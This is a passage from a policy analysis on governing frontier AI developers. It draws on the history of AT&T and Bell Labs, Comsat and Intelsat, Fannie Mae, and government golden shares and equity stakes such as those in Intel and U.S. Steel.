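Chips also lose value much faster than telephone cables. If $100 billion of chips lasted five years, customers would pay $20 billion a year in depreciation, more than twice the $9 billion that investors would receive at a 9% return. The regulator would have to estimate how long chips remain useful, and an error of one year would change customers' annual charges by billions of dollars.

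A price cap would avoid the bias toward capital. The regulator sets the price for several years ahead, usually with a yearly cut, and the company keeps whatever it saves. The FCC moved AT&T's long-distance service to price caps in 1989. But a capped company can also save money by providing worse service, and the regulator has to guess how fast costs will fall.

### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

AT&T founded Bell Laboratories in 1925. AT&T's local telephone companies paid a share of their revenue toward general research, and regulators let them recover these payments from customers. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, paid Bell Labs to develop particular products and recovered the money through equipment prices. In 1979 Western Electric's payments made up 60% of Bell Labs' budget.

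This income was steady, and because AT&T owned nearly the whole network, it could hope to use almost anything the researchers found. The staff numbered 6,000 in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers, and grew to 15,000 in 1965. They invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. But much of the work went unused. An FCC investigation in 1934 found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

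In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department intervened for AT&T, which ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory for the government, and the suit stopped during the Korean War. Under President Eisenhower, the attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". By early 1954, when word of the talks could have reached investors, AT&T's shares had outperformed those of other large companies by about 11%.

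The consent decree of January 1956 left the Bell System intact but required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and later ones at reasonable royalties. It also barred the company from every business except telecommunications. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric was still the Bell companies' exclusive supplier.

The decree was a useful experiment because it freed the patents without changing the market. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured its effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. The paper compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 others from the same years and technical fields that had the same number of earlier citations. Until 1954 the two groups were cited at the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 Bell patents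 received, on average, about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 predicted from the comparison group.

Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, and everyone else's by about 6%. Citations did not increase among four large companies that already had patent-sharing deals with AT&T and so gained nothing from the decree, which makes it unlikely that Bell's inventions had simply become more popular.

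The increase came almost entirely from outside telecommunications. Companies could use Bell's telephone patents for free, but the Bell companies still bought from Western Electric, so newcomers had nobody to sell to. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the independent semiconductor industry get started.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Patent examiners add some of the citations, and an earlier version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, estimated the rise in citations at 7%. Both that version and the journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting gain, but only outside telecommunications.

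For AI, the decree suggests that forcing a dominant developer to share its technology would help companies in other industries more than direct competitors, especially if the developer also controlled the cloud services and software through which customers reach models. But a government would need to be more careful about what it released, because publishing model weights would give everyone, including attackers, something they didn't have, whereas a transistor patent is already public when a court lets others use it.

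### How the bargain ended

AT&T defended its monopoly even against telephone accessories. It barred customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC upheld the ban, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956. The FCC did not establish a general right to attach outside equipment until 1968. In 1971 it required AT&T to connect MCI, a long-distance rival that used microwave towers, but competitors kept complaining that AT&T obstructed them.

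Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, describe one explanation. Regulators limited AT&T's earnings on local calls, so it had a reason to use its control of local lines to earn more in less regulated businesses. Equipment sales were especially well suited to this because when Western Electric charged a local Bell company more for a switch, the higher price was added to the capital on which that company's customers paid a return.

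To detect this kind of cross-subsidy, the FCC had to know what each service cost, and it often didn't. The same wires and switches carried local calls, long-distance calls and private business lines, and the FCC spent much of the 1960s and 1970s arguing over how to divide the cost among these services. Without an agreed method, it couldn't tell whether a low price for business lines was efficient or whether AT&T was subsidizing it with revenue from household customers to drive out MCI. Two former heads of the FCC bureau that supervised AT&T later testified that the agency had never been capable of regulating the company effectively.

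The Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Defense Department again objected on national security grounds, but this time William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to back down. AT&T settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms that had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms.

The local companies could now buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% compared with similar fields, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. AT&T and its former subsidiaries filed 24% fewer patents than expected, but no fewer important ones.

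This is strong evidence against the claim that only a protected monopoly could have paid for the country's telephone research. It is weaker evidence about basic science, because much of that work is never patented. In 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, withdrew from basic physics research.

### Does the bargain suit AI?

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, are enough like electric infrastructure to justify the same regulation. It also cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. Price controls would do nothing about that risk, and licensing can address it without granting anyone a monopoly, so the case for utility regulation has to rest on the economics.

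A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models. Training is expensive, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. If a model costs $5 billion to train and has 100 million customers, the training cost is $50 per customer. If two companies each spend $5 billion on equally good models and split the customers evenly, it is $100 per customer.

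So far the prediction hasn't come true at the frontier, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all releasing leading models in late 2026. Customers can switch between them far more easily than households could switch between telephone companies whose networks weren't connected. AT&T's monopoly was also less natural than it looked. Local wires were costly to duplicate, but long-distance service and equipment proved open to competition once the government allowed it. Giving one AI developer a protected market now would repeat the mistake made with AT&T, with less justification.

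Utility regulation also works best when technology changes slowly. Reviewing a company's rates can take a year, which was tolerable when a telephone exchange lasted for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and competition has been quickly cutting the price of older capabilities. A regulator might not work out a fair price for a model until few customers still wanted it.

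AI output is also hard to measure. A minute of telephone conversation in 1960 was much like any other, but a thousand words from one AI model may be worth far more than a thousand from another. Developers already charge by the amount of text, and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026) reports Sam Altman's prediction that people will buy intelligence by the meter, like electricity. A developer with a fixed price could have its model do less reasoning on each question, and customers might not notice.

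The duty to serve is a more serious problem. A telephone company has to connect anyone who pays and should not ask what they talk about, but a frontier developer should sometimes turn customers away, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organizations. A literal duty to serve would give everyone something like the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded. A law could make exceptions for dangerous uses, but somebody would have to decide which uses were dangerous, and the company would lose much of its freedom to be more cautious than the law.

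The most attractive part of the Bell model is its long-term research funding. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to hurry a release and could spend more on safety work that takes years to produce results. AT&T's history offers some support, since the company was so unhurried that it held back useful products. But funding this research doesn't require a monopoly. The Bell System spent 2% to 3% of its revenue on research between 1966 and 1982, and a 2% levy on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $1 billion a year for safety research while leaving the developer to compete.

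Vipra and Korinek do not call for price controls. They want antitrust authorities to keep the market open and regulators to set standards for safety, privacy, reliability and interoperability. Jayapal's charter framework is closer to the 1984 break-up than to the Kingsbury bargain, since it would separate AI infrastructure from AI systems. It would also ban exclusive bundling deals and shared directors, and allow separation orders against companies that use their dominance to lock in users, according to Broadband Breakfast.

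Opponents of central regulation worry more about the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the political dangers of regulation, such as lobbying by special interests, are especially acute when one government body regulates a general-purpose technology. The paper doesn't discuss utility treatment, but its argument applies more strongly there, because the regulator would also control the company's income. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite politics but shares some of the suspicion. Vail welcomed regulation and gained a monopoly from it, and the article contends that AI executives also welcome regulation, so long as they design it.

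Governments could also provide a competitor. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues for publicly funded and governed models, possibly as a "public option" alongside private ones. In the 1930s the federal government used the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, partly as a yardstick for judging private electricity prices. A regulator that didn't trust a developer's accounts could use a public AI service in a similar way, but only for models the service could build. The service would probably have no comparable models at the frontier, where the regulator would know least about costs.

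## Government-chartered corporations such as Comsat and Fannie Mae

A government-chartered corporation is a shareholder-owned company that a legislature creates by statute for a stated public purpose, as an alternative to regulating an existing monopoly. The statute usually confines the company to one line of business, gives it privileges that other companies lack, and lets the president appoint some of its directors. American financial writers call the lenders among these corporations government-sponsored enterprises, which include Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, according to American Banker's *GSEs*.

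A state-owned company differs from a chartered corporation because the state holds the shares, takes the profits and chooses the whole board. A regulated utility is usually an ordinary company whose prices a regulator controls, although a chartered corporation can be a utility as well. A licence is open to any company that qualifies, whereas Congress writes a corporate charter for one company. Jayapal's proposed AI charters are closer to licences, despite the name, because existing companies would apply for them.

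The board of a chartered corporation makes its decisions within the limits of the statute, and investors and customers fund it. Neither the company nor the president can change its mission without an act of Congress. The two best-known American examples, Comsat and Fannie Mae, had very different outcomes.

### Comsat

In 1960 AT&T told the FCC it wanted to build a satellite system for international calls. Most of that traffic ran between the United States and Europe, but the Kennedy administration wanted a system that also reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how officials argued over who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it thought legislation would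 take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly.

Congress compromised by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) describes a company "for profit" that would not be "an agency or establishment" of the government. The act reserved half of the shares for telephone and telegraph carriers approved by the FCC. The public could buy the rest, at no more than $100 a share in the first offering, and no investor outside the carriers could own more than 10% of the voting stock.

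Comsat's board had 15 members. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six carrier seats. Congress also kept its voting shares out of the carriers' rate base, so AT&T could not earn a regulated return by buying more of them.

Several parts of the government had powers over the company:

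- The president supervised its dealings with foreign governments.
- NASA launched its satellites and gave technical advice, and Comsat paid the cost.
- The FCC regulated its rates, approved the design of the system, made it buy equipment competitively, and had to approve any borrowing or new shares after the first issue.
- The attorney general could take it to court for acting against the purposes of the Act.
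- Congress reserved the right to amend or repeal the charter at any time.

Comsat started work on 1 February 1963 and raised $200 million from investors the following year. Taxpayers had already paid for much of the early research through NASA and the Defense Department.

### Comsat's role in Intelsat

The Act required Comsat to build the system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, an international organization that owned the satellites. Members invested money and received a return, and they paid for the capacity they used. Comsat represented the United States and managed the system, hiring other companies to build the satellites.

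Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

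Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union did not set up a rival until 1971, and the rival stayed small. In its fifteenth-anniversary booklet, COMSAT claimed to have fulfilled its responsibilities "far beyond" what anyone had expected. The claim is self-promotional, but the dates support it.

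Comsat's two roles conflicted because it managed the system and also cast the largest vote on how to run it. The 1964 agreements were explicitly temporary, and the members began renegotiating them in 1969. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and Comsat handed over management by 1979.

The company then had to find other business, and its ventures included owning the Denver Nuggets basketball team in the 1990s. Meanwhile, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. Congress ended Comsat's special status in a law of March 2000, and the charter's sections on its board and financing lapsed on 17 March, according to govinfo. The defence company Lockheed Martin finished buying Comsat that August and Intelsat became a private company in 2001, without taxpayers having to rescue either.

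### Fannie Mae and the guarantee that no law contained

The federal government set up Fannie Mae in 1938 to buy mortgages from lenders, who could then use the money to lend again. In 1968 Congress turned it into a shareholder-owned company, partly to get its debts off the federal budget. Two years later Congress created a similar company, Freddie Mac. Both borrowed money to buy and hold mortgages, and both charged fees to guarantee mortgages that other investors held.

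Fannie Mae kept several privileges. It paid no state or local income tax, the Treasury could lend it up to $2.25 billion, and the president appointed five of its 18 directors. Its charter required its securities to carry a statement that the US government did not guarantee them, but investors still lent to it at nearly the government's own rate. They believed the government would rescue the company, though no law required it to, and this belief is called an implicit guarantee.

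The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2001 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had received a federal subsidy of nearly $11 billion in 2000 and had kept more than a third of it for their shareholders and managers. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that they borrowed at interest rates about 0.4 percentage points lower than those of comparable private companies.

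The estimates differ most on how much homebuyers benefited. The Budget Office estimated that the two companies lowered mortgage rates by about 0.25 percentage points, while Passmore estimated only about 0.07. On a $200,000 mortgage, those reductions would save about $500 and $140 in the first year. Nobody can observe what mortgage rates would have been without the companies, so the benefit to shareholders is easier to establish than the benefit to the public.

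### A supervisor that depended on Congress

Until 1992, Fannie Mae had no regulator dedicated to its financial safety. That year Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which was weak by design. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac funded the office, but Congress had to approve its budget every year, a constraint bank regulators don't face. Congress also set the companies' minimum capital in law at 2.5% of the assets they owned plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for others.

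Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent about $170 million on lobbying in the decade before they failed. Fannie Mae also paid for and published a 2002 paper by Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag, which put the expected cost to the government of guaranteeing $1 trillion of the companies' debt at about $2 million. The estimate assumed that the companies would hold enough capital to survive a severe slump, which their critics doubted.

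In 2004 the supervisor found that Fannie Mae had been manipulating its accounts, and the company later reduced its reported past profits by $6.3 billion. According to the supervisor's 2006 report, during the investigation executives had their lobbyists press for an inquiry into the supervisor and for a clause in a spending bill that would withhold part of the supervisor's budget until its director was replaced.

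The president's appointees did not prevent any of this. Like other directors, they owed their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the Bush administration stopped filling their five seats in 2004.

### Conservatorship

The companies bought and guaranteed many riskier loans between 2005 and 2007, after Wall Street firms had taken some of their market. At the end of 2007 they had about $1 of combined capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. House prices were already falling, and with so little capital, even moderate losses were enough to sink the companies. The Commission did not think they were a primary cause of the crisis, and their loans performed better than those that Wall Street packaged.

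In July 2008 Congress replaced the supervisor with a stronger one, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). In September the FHFA put both companies into conservatorship, meaning it runs them in place of their boards and shareholders. The Treasury promised to cover their losses and received senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares, along with the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock. The companies' lenders were repaid in full, and the existing shareholders lost nearly everything.

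The Treasury put about $191 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and had received about $301 billion in dividends by 2019. The difference overstates its gain, because in 2008 nobody knew how large the losses would be, and a private investor would have charged a great deal to take them on. The Treasury also changed the terms in 2012 to give itself nearly all the companies' profits. Shareholders sued, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million in their favour, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

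Eighteen years later, the companies are still in conservatorship and guarantee about 70% of American home loans. *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year* (Once, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae earned $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had a net worth of $119.6 billion. But its capital was negative $30 billion by the regulator's main measure, because the Treasury's senior preferred shares don't count toward it. The Treasury's claim on the two companies has grown to roughly $388 billion because, under the current terms, it rises as they retain profits.

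The Trump administration planned in 2025 to sell between 5% and 15% of the shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to raise about $30 billion. In June 2026 the president was still considering the sale but said it was "not a rush" (Bloomberg, *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). He doesn't want the sale to push up mortgage rates, and some analysts think it would. The concern comes from the implicit guarantee, which homebuyers now depend on, so removing it would be expensive and unpopular.

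The FHFA now manages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose supervisor was too weak to control them before 2008, and no comparable body checks its decisions. Bill Pulte, whom Trump appointed to lead the FHFA, fired many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both. According to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026), federal law bars the FHFA's director from holding any office in the companies, though the agency maintains that he has the authority to do so.

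### Why the gains were private and the losses public

A company that borrows cheaply gains more from it the less capital it has. Let c be its capital as a share of its assets and a its borrowing advantage. It borrows (1 − c)/c dollars for each dollar of capital, so the advantage adds this much to the yearly return on its capital:

Extra return = a × (1 − c)/c

Lenders normally charge a company more when it becomes riskier. If they expect a rescue, they don't, and the company can keep borrowing. The table uses invented figures to compare two companies that each have $100 billion in assets and borrow at 0.4 percentage points less than their competitors. Each can also make a bad bet, with an even chance of gaining $4 billion or losing $6 billion.

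| | Thin capital | Thick capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Extra yearly return from cheap borrowing | 15.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Expected result of the bet for shareholders | Gain of $0.75 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| Expected result of the bet for the public | Loss of $1.75 billion | None |

The bet loses $1 billion on average in both cases. The thinly capitalized company's shareholders still want it because, if it goes wrong, they lose only $2.5 billion and the public pays the other $3.5 billion.

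Capital requirements would have fixed much of this, but the companies fought them for years. They could do so because their charters had no end date, so the terms stayed in place unless reformers passed a law, which the companies only had to block. The companies could also justify almost any lobbying budget, since their privileges were worth billions of dollars a year indefinitely.

Comsat's charter, like Fannie Mae's, had no end date, but Intelsat's first agreements did, and the other members used the renegotiation to take away Comsat's privileges. Comsat also financed its first satellites mainly by selling shares, so its investors stood to lose their own money. The comparison is limited because Comsat was much smaller than Fannie Mae and home lending did not depend on it.

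### Would a chartered AI developer have to be rescued?

If Congress chartered a frontier developer to build models for the government and the public, with a few presidential appointees on its board, investors would probably see the charter as a sign that the government would not let it fail. That expectation would be valuable because frontier developers commit to enormous payments for computing power, reportedly more than $500 billion in Anthropic's case. If an expected rescue cut the company's cost of financing $500 billion by 0.4 percentage points, the same reduction as Fannie Mae's, it would save $2 billion a year. Competitors without a charter would pay more for financing and lose ground, which would make the chartered company harder to replace and a rescue more likely.

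The guarantee would probably be weaker than Fannie Mae's. Fannie Mae's product was a promise to pay, so the government couldn't keep the product and let the company default. An AI model, however, runs just as well after its developer's lenders have lost their money. The government could buy the weights from the bankrupt developer or pay a competitor to take over its customers. The Pentagon thought six months was enough to replace Claude, and it could keep a model running for that long without paying off the developer's loans.

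This argument assumes that another company could take over. If the charter came with a monopoly, no other company would have the staff or the models to do so, and the government would have much less choice. Chip suppliers, data centre owners and their banks could also be so exposed to one developer that its failure threatened the financial system. In that case the government would have to rescue them rather than the developer.

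A clause saying that the government won't pay the company's debts would achieve little, judging by Fannie Mae, whose securities carried a similar disclaimer before the government rescued it in 2008. It would be more useful to require enough capital to cover the company's long-term commitments, charge it for any government backing, give the charter an end date and prepare to transfer the company's models. These measures would not cover a catastrophic accident, which could cost more than any capital requirement.

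### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Intelsat has attracted more interest from AI researchers than Comsat. In a 2025 report, Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match the best people at almost any economically valuable mental work. Forethought argues from Intelsat's example that several countries can develop a strategically important technology together, and that the leading country can gain from sharing control.

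A later note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, proposes a design and a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their intelligence ties to Washington or their place in the chip supply chain.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | 52% |
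| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who does the work | Comsat, through contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Competing projects | Members promised a single system | Members ban large training runs without approval |
| End of the first agreement | Negotiations due by 1969 | Five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

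The countries, rather than the company, would decide when to deploy a model or release its weights, so the company would become a contractor. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so no single country could take the model for itself.

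The United States could win ordinary votes alone and block any major decision, but it would need its allies to pass one. The other eight founders would together own 15%, bringing the founders' total to 67%, barely over the required two-thirds. If every share carried a vote, one unhappy founder could force the United States to look for support among newer members.

Forethought itself raises several objections. AGI would have far more military value than communications satellites did, so the US government would be less willing to share it. The government also controlled every American rocket in the 1960s, so Comsat needed NASA to launch its satellites. Private companies now own nearly all the chips, and a frontier developer can train its next model without asking anyone's permission. Governments would have to persuade, buy out or ban companies that are already far ahead of them. Others would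 rather leave AGI to ordinary corporations with shareholders in many countries, an approach that could start sooner because it needs no new international organization.

The note's author also doubts the idea more now than when he first wrote about it. He now thinks progress is more likely to stay gradual even after AI starts to improve itself, and companies are more likely to solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a single project.

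Forethought wants the project to be able to slow down, but nothing in Intelsat's history shows that a coalition could agree to delay a technology that each member wanted. Congress told Comsat to build its system "as expeditiously as practicable", and everyone involved wanted the satellites up quickly.

The promise to renegotiate may also be harder to keep. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for a temporary arrangement because people will be better at designing permanent institutions with AGI's help. But it also warns that the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it turned into a world government in practice. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat because it expected its technical lead to shrink and needed other countries to host ground stations. A government whose lead was growing would have less reason to renegotiate.

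## Government equity stakes and golden shares

A government can take shares in an existing company instead of chartering a new one. The Trump administration has done this with dozens of firms since 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and the president had all raised the idea of public stakes in frontier developers.

A share can give its holder money (dividends and the sale price), votes on directors and mergers, or a veto over certain decisions. An ordinary share gives its holder money and votes, while a golden share normally gives a veto and little else.

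| Case | Money | Votes | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, since 2025 | 9.9% of the shares, with a warrant for about 5% more | Yes, but the government must nearly always vote with the board | None |
| U.S. Steel, since 2025 | None | None, but the president appoints one director | Plant closures, moving the headquarters and other listed decisions |
| BAA, Britain's airports company, 1987–2003 | £1 | None | Sale of major airports, among others |
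| ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, since 2021 | 1% | One of three board seats | Reportedly a say over content |

### Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, which Intel (2025) described as a discount to the market price. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, the government paid the $8.9 billion total with support Intel was already due to receive, rather than new spending. About $5.7 billion came from Intel's main grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

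The government's stake in Intel gives it very little control. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must back the board's nominees and proposals except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The agreement also released Intel, as far as the law allows, from its obligations under the main grant, so the government gave up conditions on Intel's conduct in return for a financial interest.

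One clause does limit what Intel can do with its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The government holds a warrant to buy 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51% within five years. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the government's holding at roughly $41 billion, or about $95 a share, after a sharp fall from $61 billion. The board can still sell the foundry, but at that price a sale that triggered the warrant would give the government about $18 billion, nearly all of it at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

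Intel's directors doubted that they could refuse the deal that gave the government its stake. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board materials unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer had warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief was advised that "rejection will have consequences". The full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request, so the account is incomplete. But it suggests that the government got the stake because it already had power over Intel, and that the shares added little to that power.

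### The U.S. Steel golden share

President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump approved the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion, and the government received one "Class G" share, which, according to the law firm Cravath, carries no economic benefit and can't be transferred.

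According to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, the holder of the golden share can veto the company's decisions to cut the promised investment, change its name or headquarters, close or idle plants, move production or jobs abroad, or buy competing American businesses. The share is permanent, but some limits on closing plants end on set dates.

U.S. Steel's charter gives the golden share's powers to Trump by name and passes them to the Commerce and Treasury departments only when he leaves office, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Any listed action the company takes without consent is void. In November 2025 Trump delegated the vetoes to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board (Trump 2025, *Letter of November 20, 2025*).

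The main test so far of the government's golden share in U.S. Steel came in September 2025, when the company said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois and then reversed itself. The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Transport Topics, 2025). David Burritt, the company's chief executive, later denied that Trump had vetoed anything but accepted that closing a plant would need approval (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). Asked in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered "a little bit" and summed up its approach as "noses in, fingers out" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). These accounts are consistent if the company gave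 way to the threat without a formal veto, in which case the public will seldom learn what the share has changed.

The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the government's golden share in U.S. Steel. A typical security agreement sets fixed prohibitions, while a golden share lets the company argue its case each time it wants to take a restricted action. The article also predicts that legal challenges will fail, because the law on foreign takeovers lets the president impose conditions on a purchase that threatens national security, and courts can't review his finding that it does. But most frontier developers are American companies with no foreign buyer, so this law would rarely apply to them. The law also covers some minority foreign investments in sensitive technology, so the government might be able to impose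 conditions when a foreign fund buys shares in a developer.

### Golden shares in Britain and China

Britain made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when the government sold state companies but wanted to prevent unwelcome takeovers. It kept one special share in each of British Telecom, Rolls-Royce, BAA and others. In 1989, however, it gave up its share in the carmaker Jaguar early so that Ford could buy the company.

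The European Court of Justice ruled against several golden shares because they deterred investors from other member states. In 2002 it rejected France's powers over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which required a minister to approve large shareholdings in advance but set no criteria for approval. In 2003 it struck down Britain's share in BAA, which required government consent to sell major airports and barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes. But the court upheld Belgium's powers over its gas pipelines because the minister could object to a decision only after the company had made it, had to act within strict deadlines and for reasons connected with energy supply, and could have those objections challenged in court. The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel would probably not meet these conditions.

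In China, state-backed investors hold "special management shares" in technology companies, usually 1% of a key subsidiary. In 2021, one such investor bought a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and named one of its three directors. TikTok, which ByteDance owns, has said the arrangement concerned licences for news services in China. Companies there already depend on the state for licences, so the shares may add little to the state's power beyond a permanent seat on the board.

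### Forty-one holdings and the law

The federal government has taken or announced stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The count comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government ownership. Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the 41 as announced but not closed, 15 as closed and four as partly closed. The count excludes stakes in individual projects, as well as investments by the International Development Finance Corporation, which has had clear authority to buy shares since 2018.

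Cato Institute's *The Government’s Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* argues that none of the laws behind the other deals expressly lets officials buy shares in American companies. The laws authorize grants, loans and "other transactions", the flexible agreements that the Pentagon also uses to buy AI. Congress expressly allowed share purchases in the bank rescue of 2008 and the pandemic relief of 2020, but rejected the idea for the CHIPS Act. Cato opposes the deals, but Intel also warned investors in a filing that a court, Congress or a later administration could find its deal unauthorized or void.

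The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would expressly authorise the Pentagon, until 2037, to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. AI developers are not on the list. Another provision would require the Pentagon to show the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past deals within 30 days.

### Proposals for frontier developers

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of its shares. Other leading developers would give equal stakes, and a fund modelled on Alaska's would hold them all (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports*, 2026). Alaska's fund invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion (Avcioglu, *OpenAI proposes 5%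 stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the other developers would agree. Anthropic had instead been considering a "digital dividend" of payments to Americans, funded by taxes on the AI sector.

Sanders introduced a bill in June for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of major AI companies, which they would pay in shares. RTTNews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reports that the bill had not advanced by July and that OpenAI's plan would probably also need Congress to act. If the shares carried ordinary votes, Sanders's 50% would come close to nationalization, because no one could win a shareholder vote against the government. He wants to spend the money on health care, education and housing. According to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026),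 Republicans would probably prefer tax cuts, and a separate fund outside the ordinary budget could bring further fights over who controls it.

Trump has called public stakes in the AI giants "a beautiful thing". He told Time magazine that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but flatly rejected nationalizing the leading labs, according to the Italian broadcaster TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. His administration has also considered a stake in Nvidia, but by early December officials had not raised the idea with the company (The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*). The government converted Intel's federal grants into shares, but Nvidia has no comparable grants to convert.

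### What a safety rule would cost the government

If the government owned 5% of a developer worth $1.4 trillion, its stake would be worth $70 billion. If its regulators then adopted a safety rule that cut the developer's value by a tenth, the government's own shares would lose $7 billion.

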